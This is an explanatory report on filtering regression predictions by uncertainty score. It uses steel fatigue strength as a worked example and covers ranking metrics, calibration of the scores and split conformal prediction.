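# Filtering out high-error regression predictions by their uncertainty, and testing the filter in deployment

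## How a confidence filter for regression works

Regression models predict numbers, such as a house price, tomorrow's temperature, or the load at which a steel part will crack. Many of them also give each prediction an uncertainty score, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. A confidence filter accepts predictions with scores below a threshold and flags the rest. It has to do this before anyone knows the true values. The filter is useful if most of the large errors are among the flagged predictions.

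Researchers also call this selective regression, or regression with a reject option. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) covers the wider family of models that can abstain when they are likely to be wrong. The idea began with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. Researchers applied it to regression later, and *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) still described rejection in regression as "extremely rarely considered".

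Steel fatigue is a useful running example. Fatigue is cracking under repeated stress, at loads well below those that would break the part in one pull. Measuring a steel's resistance to it takes many load cycles on a test rig. Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, trained a model to predict the result instead. The data covered 437 steel samples with strengths from 225 to 1,190 megapascals (MPa), each described by 25 features of its chemistry and processing. On steels held back from training, the model's average error was 18.3 MPa. The model is accurate on average, but an engineer cannot tell from that figure whether the prediction for a particular new steel is off by 5 MPa or by 70.

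Suppose the engineer also has an uncertainty score u(x) for each steel x. The filter uses the prediction if u(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold, and abstains otherwise. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) gives this rule for selective prediction in general.

The right threshold τ depends on what happens to the flagged steels. A metallurgist might review them, the laboratory might run the fatigue test after all, or the designer might use a safe default, such as the lowest strength on record for that type of steel. Each option has drawbacks, so abstentions need to be limited. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* caps the fraction of cases on which the predictor may abstain, so a laboratory with room to test one steel in ten would set τ near the 90th percentile of past scores. Chow's approach assigns a penalty to each abstention and weighs it against the penalty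 for a mistake.

### Why regression is different

The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) explain that accuracy, a classification metric, does not carry over to regression because only a prediction exactly equal to the true value would count as correct. By that standard, a regressor that predicts 612 MPa for a steel that measures 611 MPa is wrong, as is nearly every other prediction it makes. Regression errors vary in size, so calling a prediction wrong is meaningful only once someone has set a tolerance.

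The tolerance is an engineering decision that affects which predictions the filter should catch. An error of 18.3 MPa is about 8% of the strength of the weakest steel in Boruah's data and 1.5% of the strongest, so which predictions count as failures depends on whether the limit is in MPa or per cent. The direction of the error can also matter, because overestimating a steel's strength may lead to a broken part, while underestimating it only wastes metal. The examples below use a tolerance of 40 MPa in either direction.

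A second difference between regression and classification is that a plain regressor outputs only a prediction, such as 612, with no confidence score. A neural-network classifier usually outputs class probabilities, and the highest of them can serve as a confidence score without any addition to the model, although Rabanser notes that it runs too high on ambiguous inputs. A regressor needs some addition to produce a score, and the additions in use measure different things.

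### Data noise and model ignorance

A prediction can be wrong for two reasons. Fatigue tests on steels that look identical give somewhat different results, and this noise, called "aleatoric" uncertainty, remains however much training data is added. The training data may also contain too few similar steels for the model to make a good estimate, which is called "epistemic" uncertainty and can be reduced with more data.

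Both kinds of uncertainty appear in *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), which predicted how the strength of concrete develops as it cures. The team retrained their model in six phases as the set of tested mixes grew, and its 95% bands narrowed from roughly ±6–17 MPa at 28 days in the early phases to ±1–9 MPa for most points in the last. They also tested three specimens of every mix, and the three results did not agree exactly. Adding other mixes to the training set does not reduce that disagreement.

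*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that, for many practical purposes, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. Suppose two batches of steel share all 25 recorded features but came from furnaces running at slightly different temperatures. The difference in their strength is noise to a model that isn't given the furnace temperature, but a model that is given it can learn to predict part of that difference.

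The distinction determines what a filter's flag means. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a predictor that abstains based on model ignorance alone. It penalizes each prediction by its regret, the loss beyond what the best possible predictor would have incurred, and applies a fixed penalty for abstaining. A prediction for a steel whose tests scatter by 60 MPa would pass such a filter as long as it was in the middle of the scatter. That suits someone choosing which steels to test next to improve the model, but not the engineer, for whom a 60 MPa error is harmful whatever its cause.

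### Where the scores come from

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several models on the same task and take the standard deviation of their predictions. Boruah fitted 100 models, each to a random resample of the training steels. For neural networks, Valdenegro-Toro gives five models as typical, differing only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation reflects only model uncertainty, because models that all predict the average strength correctly will give the same prediction however widely the measured strengths scatter around it.

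*High-Throughput Exploration of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys for Strength and Plasticity* (2025) combines three ensembles, one each of neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, and computes the uncertainty score as the square root of the weighted average of their variances. This formula omits the differences between the ensembles' mean predictions, so the score can be low when the models within each ensemble agree but the three ensembles disagree with one another.

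A network can **predict a variance** σ² alongside its mean prediction μ. The training data doesn't include correct variances, so the network learns σ² through the loss. The usual loss for each example is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², where y is the measured value. For a given error, this loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error, so training pushes σ² higher for inputs where errors tend to be large. The predicted variance measures noise in the data, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that it is not valid outside the range of the training data.

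An ensemble of such two-output networks covers both sources of uncertainty. Its total variance is the average of the predicted variances (noise) plus the variance of the predicted means (ignorance). If five networks predict 600, 610, 620, 630 and 640 MPa, each with a standard deviation of 15 MPa, the noise variance is 225 and the ignorance variance is 200, so the total standard deviation is about 20.6 MPa.

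**Gaussian-process variance.** A Gaussian process is a model that predicts by similarity to known examples and yields a variance along with each prediction. Haußmann and colleagues give the variance of the underlying curve at a new input x\* as

σ\*² = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

Here k measures the similarity of two inputs, k\* holds the similarities between x\* and the training inputs, K holds those among the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much nearby training examples reduce it. The measured strengths affect the result only through the fitted settings of k and σ². The variance for an actual measurement includes an additional σ², so it covers both noise and uncertainty from limited data. In the standard version, which Boruah used, σ² is the same for every steel, so adding it doesn't change their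 order, and the filter ranks steels only by the uncertainty from limited data.

The same variance can be used to choose new calculations as well as to filter predictions. *Robust Property Design Under Composition Uncertainty* (2026) used it over 20 rounds to pick the alloy compositions for which another strength calculation would be most informative.

**The width of a quantile interval.** Boruah also trained one model to predict the 5th percentile of strength and another to predict the 95th. The training loss is asymmetric. For the 95th percentile, it penalizes a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The uncertainty score is the difference between the two predictions. Where there are plenty of examples, the score reflects noise in the data, but it doesn't separately account for uncertainty from a lack of data.

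**Distance from the training data.** A prediction is less trustworthy when the steel is unlike any in the training set. The distance to the steel's nearest neighbours in that set, computed from the recorded features or a network's internal representation, measures how unfamiliar it is. Valdenegro-Toro describes versions for classifiers, which measure closeness to each class, but a regressor can use distance to the training examples directly. This distance reflects uncertainty from a lack of similar training examples but not from noise in the data, and it is not in MPa.

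**A second model can be trained to predict the size of the first model's errors.** Boruah split the training steels into five parts, fitted the strength model on four, recorded its errors on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been held out once. Otherwise, the second model would learn from errors on steels the first had already fitted, which are misleadingly small. Each recorded error combines noise and ignorance, so where training data exist, the predicted error reflects both without separating them. Boruah used the predicted errors to scale prediction intervals, but they can serve directly as a filter's score.

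An uncertainty score may not measure in practice what it should in principle. Valdenegro-Toro compared several methods on a noisy sine curve, using training sets of different sizes. The spread of ensemble predictions shrank clearly as the training set grew. Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns a single network with random units switched off, should also measure uncertainty from a lack of data, but it gave about the same uncertainty at every size.

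### Two meanings of "coverage"

In work on filtering, "coverage" means the fraction of cases the system answers, but in work on prediction intervals, such as *Predictive Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification of Fatigue Life in Metal Alloys* (2025), it means the fraction of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Rabanser's background chapter uses both meanings within a few paragraphs. "90% coverage" may therefore mean that a filter accepted 90% of the steels or that 90% of the measured strengths fell inside their intervals, and neither implies the other.

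This report calls the share of predictions that the filter accepts the "answered share", and the share of prediction intervals that contain the true value "interval coverage". The "accepted error" is the error among accepted predictions, which the filtering literature calls "selective risk". It can be measured as the average size of the errors or as the share of them above the tolerance. The example that follows uses both.

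### Ten predictions, two thresholds

The figures below are invented. The steels are listed in order of their scores, which are stated standard deviations, and all values are in MPa.

| Steel | Predicted strength | Uncertainty score | Measured strength | Error | Above 40? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 480 | 8 | 485 | 5 | |
| 2 | 530 | 10 | 518 | 12 | |
| 3 | 455 | 12 | 458 | 3 | |
| 4 | 610 | 14 | 558 | 52 | yes |
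| 5 | 505 | 17 | 514 | 9 | |
| 6 | 640 | 20 | 622 | 18 | |
| 7 | 390 | 24 | 404 | 14 | |
| 8 | 870 | 31 | 915 | 45 | yes |
| 9 | 945 | 42 | 934 | 11 | |
| 10 | 1,040 | 55 | 969 | 71 | yes |

With no filter, the errors add up to 240, an average of 24 MPa, and three of the ten are large.

With a threshold of 30, steels 1 to 7 pass, so the answered share is 70%. Their errors sum to 113 MPa, which gives an accepted error of 16.1 MPa, and one of the seven errors is large (14%, down from 30%). The filter rejects two of the three large errors, but it also sends steel 9 to the laboratory, although that prediction's error is not large.

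Tightening the threshold to 15 lets only steels 1 to 4 pass, so the answered share falls to 40%. Their errors sum to 72 MPa, which makes the accepted error 18.0 MPa, and one of the four errors is large, a rate of 25%. Both figures are worse than before because the stricter filter rejects three good predictions and keeps steel 4, which has a large error but a low score. Flagging more predictions helps only to the extent that the scores rank the predictions by error. The removal curve, which plots the accepted error at every threshold, shows how far flagging more continues to help.

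### Three views of a trustworthy filter

Some people hold that only the order of the scores matters, since multiplying every score and the threshold by ten leaves the filter accepting the same steels. Others hold that the scores must also be the right size, so that predictions with a stated standard deviation of 14 MPa have a root-mean-square error of 14 MPa. Still others apply the requirement to the filter's output and want a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that the error among accepted predictions stays below a chosen limit.

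Steel 4 is a difficult case for all of them, and much of the disagreement is about how to interpret it. Its score may have been faulty, or the score may have been reasonable and the measurement unusually far off by chance, which no score could have predicted. Two other questions are whether intervals with the correct coverage would have helped to flag it, and which of these properties, if any, will still hold if next year's steels come from a different mill.

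## The view that a filter needs only the right order

On this view, the scale of the scores doesn't matter, because the filter only compares each score with a threshold. An ensemble whose standard deviations are all half the correct size filters exactly as well as a corrected one. A distance to the nearest training steels can be fairly compared with a standard deviation as a filter score, although it isn't in MPa.

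The view fits the common situation in which a laboratory can test only some of its steels, say one in ten. It can pick out the riskiest tenth without knowing how large the errors will be. The order of the scores is also easy to check, because the errors become known once the measurements arrive, and anyone can then see whether the largest errors had the highest scores. Nobody can observe the correct uncertainty of a single prediction, and *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) notes that its benchmarks contain no "ground-truth uncertainties" for that reason.

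### The best rule for a fixed share of rejections

Let f\*(x) be the average measured strength of steels with features x, and let σ²(x) be the variance of the measurements around that average. If a model predicts f(x), its expected squared error on such a steel is

E[(Y − f(x))² | x] = σ²(x) + (f\*(x) − f(x))²

The first term is noise and the second is error from the model itself. Suppose the loss is the squared error for each accepted prediction and a fixed penalty c for each rejected one. The best possible predictor has f = f\*, so its second term is zero, and it should accept a steel when σ²(x) ≤ c. With c = 1,600 MPa², it rejects every steel whose measurements have a standard deviation above 40 MPa.

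The scale still matters in this version because the rule compares a variance with a penalty. It doesn't matter if the laboratory instead fixes the share of cases to reject. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* proves that, among all predictors that reject at most a share ε of cases, the one with the lowest squared error on accepted cases predicts f\* and rejects the share ε with the highest σ²(x). The proof assumes that no variances are tied. If a filter accepted a steel with variance 2,500 and rejected one with variance 400, swapping them would lower the error on accepted cases without changing the share rejected. Such a swap is always possible unless the filter already rejects the cases with the highest variances.

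In the same analysis, the loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the steel's true variance and the threshold. At a threshold of 1,600, the loss is 100 for wrongly accepting a steel with variance 1,700 and 2,000 for wrongly accepting one with variance 3,600. A filter with one fixed threshold therefore needs much less than a perfect order, because mistakes near the threshold add little loss and the order among the accepted steels has no effect.

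In practice σ²(x) is unknown, so the procedure in the paper estimates it by fitting the strength model on measured steels and then fitting a second model to the squared errors. It computes this estimate for N further steels and sets the threshold at the value that a share ε of them exceed. These steels need composition and processing records but no strength measurements, because the threshold depends only on the distribution of the estimates. The expected gap between the intended and actual share of rejections shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This result uses an inequality under which the observed distribution of N estimates is off by β or more anywhere with probability at most 2exp(−2Nβ²). With 1,000 such steels, the actual share has a 95% chance of being within about 4 percentage points of the target, provided future steels come from the same population.

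The experiments used 100 random splits of each of two public data sets, one on the toxicity of 546 chemicals to a fish and the other with 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. On the airfoil data, rejecting half the cases halved the mean squared error of a random forest, which corresponds to a 29% cut in root-mean-square error. The filter failed for one combination of model and data. The error of a support vector machine, another type of regression model, did not fall steadily on the toxicity data as more cases were rejected. The researchers suspected a poor variance estimate, so they kept the same predictions and took the variance from a random forest instead. This changed only the order in which cases were rejected, and the error then fell as expected.

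### The right order depends on the loss

The rule above is optimal for squared error. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, extend it to models that predict a whole distribution of possible values. Their loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted cumulative distribution H with the measured value y:

CRPS(H, y) = ∫ (H(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du

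The indicator 1{y ≤ u} is 0 when u is below the measured value y and 1 otherwise. The CRPS of a single-number prediction equals its absolute error. For a fixed share of rejections, the best rule rejects the cases with the largest ∫ F(u)(1 − F(u)) du, where F is the true distribution of the target for each case. This integral, the entropy of the CRPS, is the expected score of a perfect forecast.

If every distribution is normal, the CRPS entropy is proportional to the standard deviation, so ranking by entropy and ranking by variance give the same order. With other distributions, the two orders can differ. Suppose one steel measures 600 MPa in 95% of tests and 400 MPa in the other 5%, because of a hidden flaw. Another measures 570 or 630 MPa equally often. The first has the higher variance (1,900 against 900 MPa²), but the second has the higher entropy (15 against 9.5 MPa). A filter built for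 squared error therefore rejects the first steel before the second, and one built for the CRPS does the reverse. If the model predicts the average and the tolerance is 40 MPa, only the first steel ever produces an error above the tolerance. The right order is therefore undefined until someone chooses which errors count and how much.

Dombry and Zaoui tested their rule on 1,030 concrete mixes with strengths from 2.33 to 82.6 MPa, among other data. A random forest adapted to predict distributions had an average CRPS of 3.55 with no rejections, 3.23 with 10% rejected and 2.61 with half rejected. A nearest-neighbour model's average CRPS fell from 5.80 with no rejections to 3.63 with 90% rejected, which was still slightly worse than the forest with no rejections.

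These rules also rely on an estimated variance, which can be wrong. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, note that the estimate is least reliable where there is little training data, so a filter may accept an unfamiliar steel because its estimated variance happens to be low. They accept a prediction only if a statistical test shows that the true variance is below the limit. The test lowers the limit by a margin that grows as the training data around x become sparser. If the margin is 10% in a well-covered region and 60% in a sparse one, a limit of 1,600 becomes 1,440 for one steel and 640 for the other. Where data are too sparse, the method rejects the prediction regardless of the estimated variance. Because the margin differs between steels, it changes their order as well as the scale of the scores.

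### Measuring the order

**Spearman rank correlation** compares two orderings. Rank the n predictions by uncertainty score and again by size of error, and let d be the difference between a prediction's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The value is 1 when the orders agree fully, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the ten steels in the earlier example, the squared differences sum to 70, so ρ = 1 − 420/990 = 0.58. Steels 4 and 9 account for 50 of the 70. Steel 4 has the fourth-lowest score but the second-largest error, while steel 9 has the second-highest score but the fourth-smallest error. Even an ideal score would usually give a ρ below 1, because chance affects each error.

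Spearman correlation does not measure how large the errors are. If the prediction for steel 10 had been off by 700 MPa instead of 71, flagging it would be far more valuable, but ρ would still be 0.58.

The **removal curve** shows how the average error of the remaining predictions changes as predictions are removed one at a time, starting with the highest uncertainty score. The **oracle curve** removes the largest actual errors first, which is the best any score could do and is possible only after the measurements are in. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018), which deals with estimating how each pixel moves between video frames, introduced the difference between the two curves as the sparsification error. Each method makes its own errors and so has its own oracle curve, and subtracting that curve allows a fairer comparison between methods.

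For the ten steels, in MPa:

| Steels removed | Average error left, removing by score | Average error left, oracle | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

AUSE, the area under the sparsification error, condenses the gaps into one number:

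AUSE = ∫₀¹ [E_score(r) − E_oracle(r)] dr

Here r is the fraction removed and E is the average error of the remaining predictions. With ten steels, removing one raises r by 0.1, so AUSE is about 0.1 times the sum of the gaps, or 4.5 MPa. A lower AUSE is better, and 0 means that the scores put the steels in exactly the same order as the errors do.

An AUSE in MPa is hard to compare between models. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), on reconstructing three-dimensional fields from images, warns that the raw AUSE depends on both the size of the errors and the quality of the ranking, so a more accurate model can have a lower AUSE even if its uncertainty scores are no better. A normalized AUSE divides the raw one by the area between the curve for a random order and the oracle curve. Random removal leaves the expected average error unchanged, so its curve is flat, at 24 MPa for the ten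 steels. The area between that line and the oracle curve is 13.6 MPa, which gives a normalized AUSE of 4.5/13.6, or 0.33, where 0 matches the oracle and 1 is no better than chance. With the 700 MPa error on steel 10, the raw AUSE would stay the same, but the normalized one would fall to 0.06.

The choice of average also affects AUSE. *ImmuVis* (2026), a model for tissue images, uses root-mean-square error for its main AUSE and reports a second version with mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers. After the filter removes the three most uncertain steels, steel 4 accounts for 46% of the remaining absolute error but 78% of the remaining squared error. The squared version suits someone who is mainly worried about rare large errors, as does a plot of the share of errors above the tolerance.

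A single area can also be a poor guide to how well the filter works at the threshold in use. *U²Flow* (2026) compared its uncertainty scores with those of another optical-flow method, PDC-Net+, on the KITTI driving data. PDC-Net+ was slightly better when few predictions were removed, and U²Flow was better over the wider range, so the better choice depends on how much the filter will remove. In the steel example, a laboratory that tests only the most uncertain steel gets the same result as the oracle, but three-quarters of the AUSE comes from removing four or more steels, which this laboratory will never do.

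### Filtering results from chemistry and cell biology

Ray, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ML Workflows for Screening Degradation-Relevant Properties of Forever Chemicals*, predicted properties of 626 fluorinated compounds that persist in the environment, including polarizability, which is how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. They trained a Gaussian process on 532 of the molecules and compared its predictions for the other 94 with quantum-chemical calculations. The Pearson correlation between the model's uncertainty and its absolute error was 0.68. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so a few extreme cases can raise it. They also report a mean error of 28.4 Bohr³ in the most uncertain quarter of molecules and 8.9 in the least uncertain quarter, a ratio of 3.2.

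The mean errors of 28.4 and 8.9 cannot describe equal quarters of the test set. If they did, the mean error over all 94 molecules would be at least 9.3, even if the model had made no errors on the other half, but it was 9.20. The groups must be unequal or include other molecules. The correlation is still good evidence that the scores carry information about the errors, but the ratio of 3.2 is weak evidence of how much filtering would reduce the error.

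The comparison also omits the middle of the range, where a threshold might well fall, and does not give the error among accepted predictions for any fixed threshold. Nor does it include a simpler alternative, such as flagging every molecule with ten or more carbon atoms. That rule might catch many of the same cases without any uncertainty estimate, because both the high uncertainties and the outlying errors occurred mainly in long-chain molecules, which were scarce in the training data.

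Cheng, Chi and colleagues (2025) removed predictions in *PRESCRIBE*. Their model predicts how altering a gene changes the activity of other genes in a cell, including for genes absent from its training data. The confidence score sums measures of how much similar training data exists and how tightly the predicted outcomes cluster. Part of the training loss rewards the model for matching a reference order of cases derived from the measured cells, so the design follows the ranking view directly.

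The team dropped the least confident 5% and then 10% of predictions on three data sets. Their model was the only one tested that improved consistently across the accuracy measures, and they report gains of over 3% against comparable baselines. But a gain over another model reflects both the filter and any difference between the models. The test sets contained 32, 384 and 272 gene alterations. In the smallest, 10% is about three alterations, so removing a single one by chance can change the result.

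The results of the control with random removals are hard to explain. Without filtering, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was 58.4%, and after random removal of 5% of cases it averaged 53.4% over ten repetitions. If these figures are averages over the gene alterations, the removed cases would have needed an average correlation well above 100%, which is impossible. In that case, something other than the removal must have differed between the two runs, so the control cannot show how much of the gain came from ordering the cases by confidence score. The study also measures accuracy by correlation, which is a poor guide to how many errors exceed a tolerance, and it doesn't test rejection rates above 10%.

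### Total uncertainty or ignorance alone

The 2020 theorem ranks cases by noise because it allows the best possible predictor, which has no ignorance left. A real model also makes mistakes of its own, and the expected squared error then includes the second term in the equation above. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out what this means for the choice of score. To minimize the accepted error of a given model, rank by the total of noise and ignorance. To minimize regret, the part of the error that a perfect model would avoid, rank by ignorance alone. If both have limits, the best score is a weighted sum,

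(1 − w) × noise + w × ignorance, with w between ½ and 1

Suppose one steel has a noise variance of 1,600 and an ignorance variance of 25, and a second has 100 and 900. With equal weights, the first steel ranks as riskier, because its variances sum to 1,625 and the second's sum to 1,000. The second ranks as riskier once w, the weight on ignorance variance, exceeds about 0.63. An engineer who will be harmed by any large error should use equal weights.

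Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods on images that had each been labelled by several people, using the spread of the labels to estimate the noise. Most of the data sets are for classification, but one is for a regression task, predicting a person's age from a photograph. On the age data, the ranking of the methods by accepted error agreed closely with their ranking by regret (Spearman correlation 0.92). On one set of tree images, the correlation was only 0.25. The two rankings agree when the cases with high total error are also the ones the model has learned least well, and they differ when most of the remaining error is noise.

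Estimating noise and ignorance separately helped little, even where the distinction mattered. On the two data sets where total error and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than the best single estimate, for the median method. For most filters, estimating total error well matters more than carefully separating its causes.

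The study also found that a model's epistemic uncertainty is not always a good guide to which cases to measure next. On most of the image-classification data, using the model's true regret to choose which cases to label did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, but on the age data it did 2.8% to 7.5% better. A measurement is most useful when it improves predictions for many other cases, and a model's epistemic uncertainty can be high for a steel unlike any other that anyone plans to use.

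### Models trained to predict errors

If total error is what counts, a second model can be trained directly on the errors, as Boruah did for steel. This requires no theory of where the errors come from. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to forecasts of monthly and quarterly series, such as tourist numbers. They ran a forecasting model at many past dates, recorded its errors, and converted each error to its percentile within its own series. They then trained a second model to predict that percentile from features of the recent values, such as their trend and variability. The second model can reject a forecast before the forecasting model runs.

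On new periods of the series used for training, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual error percentiles was between 0.71 and 0.90. The team then moved to different collections of series, adjusted the second model on earlier data from them, and set thresholds for several rejection rates. These are the average errors of the accepted forecasts for monthly tourism with one of their two forecasting models, as a fraction of the size of the values:

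| Score used to reject | None rejected | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned error predictor | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.215 |
| Variability of recent errors | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.228 |
| Width of prediction interval | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| Oracle | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.172 |

The learned predictor cut the error by a quarter when it rejected 40% of forecasts. Rejecting the widest intervals made the accepted forecasts worse than having no filter, because wider intervals tended to have smaller errors (Spearman correlation −0.27). No threshold can correct a filter that ranks forecasts this way, which is the best argument for checking the order first.

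The simple score in the second row, which measures only how much the recent errors have varied, did almost as well as the learned one. On quarterly series from another collection, with the other forecasting model, the simple score did better at rejection rates of 5% and 10%, though the difference over all rates was not statistically significant. A learned error predictor should have to beat a baseline like this before anyone relies on it.

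Training on percentiles also hides differences in error size between series. An average month has a target near 0.5 in both an erratic series and a steady one, although the error may be far larger in the erratic series. The method learns which months are hard for a given series, so it is less suited to finding every forecast whose error exceeds one fixed tolerance. Inácio and colleagues note that it estimates relative risk and gives no calibrated guarantee.

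### AlphaFold's confidence score

The most widely used learned error predictor may be the one in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. For each amino acid, AlphaFold outputs a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that predicts how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match the experimental structure. A higher score means higher confidence, so a filter keeps predictions with high scores and flags those with low scores.

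Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compared pLDDT with the true accuracy of 10,795 protein chains and found a Pearson correlation of 0.76. The correlation is strong and the sample is large, but the comparison is between whole chains, and biologists often want to know whether one small region is right.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) checked such regions independently in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, comparing predictions with electron density maps from X-ray crystallography. Many predictions matched the maps very closely, but others did not, even where pLDDT was very high. Some were distorted overall or had large parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other, and some were wrong in local details. pLDDT can be high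 despite wrong angles partly because it concerns distances between neighbours, which can all be correct while two distant parts of the protein are badly placed. A filter on pLDDT therefore has little chance of catching that error.

Users of AlphaFold commonly apply the same cut-offs, such as 70 or 90, to every protein. They assume that a score of 90 indicates the same accuracy for any protein. Having the predictions in the right order is enough to select the best tenth of them, but not to justify that assumption.

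## The view that stated uncertainty must match the size of errors

People who use predictions often state what they need in physical units. A machinist accepts a predicted dimension if it is probably within 1 mm, and the engineer in the steel example accepts a prediction if its error is probably under 40 MPa. Ranking predictions by uncertainty is not enough to apply either rule, because in a bad batch even the least uncertain 10% of predictions may be off by more than 40 MPa. The uncertainty scores must also match the size of the errors.

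*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A clinician will prescribe a drug if some quantity in a patient exceeds a limit, and a model predicts that the quantity does. From the prediction alone, the clinician can conclude only that the quantity is more likely than not to exceed the limit. If a 95% interval lies wholly above the limit, treatment is a safe choice. If the interval straddles the limit, another measurement may be worthwhile. But if the intervals labelled 95% contain the true value only 80% of the time, the clinician will be too confident in the decision.

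Similarly, suppose a design needs steel with a strength of 600 MPa, and the model predicts 640 MPa with a stated standard deviation of 20 MPa. If errors are normally distributed, the steel has a 2.3% chance of being too weak. If the standard deviation is really 40 MPa, the chance is 16%. Halving every steel's standard deviation would therefore understate this steel's risk by a factor of seven, even though it would not change how the steels rank by uncertainty.

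A threshold in MPa has the same weakness. Normally distributed errors exceed 40 MPa at most 5% of the time if their standard deviation is 20.4 MPa or less, so the engineer might set τ at 20.4. If every score is half the true standard deviation, this filter accepts steels with true standard deviations of up to 41 MPa, and errors at that limit exceed 40 MPa about a third of the time.

Frömbgen, Surzhikova and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry*, define an error as one deviation from a reference value and an uncertainty as the expected distribution of the error while it is still unknown. Each prediction has only one error, so checking the size of the uncertainty scores takes many predictions. The main checks differ in which predictions they pool.

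### Interval coverage

Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, describes the simplest check, which pools all the predictions and compares the interval coverage with the stated level. For the ten steels, intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations should contain 95% of the measurements, and they contain nine of ten, missing only steel 4. Intervals of ±1 standard deviation should contain 68%, and they contain six of ten.

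Ten steels are too few to show whether the scores are at fault. The standard error of a measured coverage is √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the expected coverage and M is the number of independent cases. For the 68% intervals here, that is 15 percentage points with ten steels and would be 1.5 points with 1,000.

### Split conformal prediction

Intervals with the wrong coverage can be widened or narrowed until the coverage is right. Conformal prediction is a way of doing this that comes with a proof. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a regression model f with an uncertainty score u, it works as follows:

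1. Set aside n measured steels that played no part in training.
2. For each one, divide the size of the error by the score: s = |y − f(x)| / u(x).
3. Choose α, the share of intervals that may miss. Sort the n ratios from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This ratio is q̂.
4. For a new steel, state the interval f(x) ± q̂ · u(x).

Suppose the ten steels serve as the calibration set and the engineer wants 80% intervals. Their ratios, in ascending order, are 0.25, 0.26, 0.53, 0.58, 0.63, 0.90, 1.20, 1.29, 1.45 and 3.71. The position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so q̂ is the ninth ratio, 1.45. A new steel with a prediction of 700 MPa and a score of 20 gets the interval 671 to 729 MPa.

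The proof rests on symmetry. If the new steel is exchangeable with the ten, its own ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 positions among them. It is no larger than the ninth-smallest calibration ratio with probability 9/11, or 82%. In general, if no ratios are tied,

1 − α ≤ P(interval contains Y) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound holds even with ties. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) stresses that the result applies to any given predictor, and that the training data does not have to come from the same distribution as the rest of the data. The score u does not have to be in MPa. If u is a distance to the nearest training steels, q̂ converts it into MPa.

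Small calibration sets can make intervals very wide. For 90% intervals, the position is 10, so q̂ is steel 4's ratio of 3.71 and the new steel's interval widens to ±74 MPa. For 95% intervals, the position is 11, but there are only 10 calibration steels, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration steels.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Any one set gives coverage somewhat above or below the target, and Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of that coverage. With ten calibration steels and an 80% target, there is a 15% chance that the true coverage is below 70%. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases for most purposes.

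The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, which matters more for filtering. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Intervals that always contain the true value in group A and never in group B have exactly 90% coverage. If group B were the stainless steels, an engineer working only with stainless steel would get intervals that never contain the true value.

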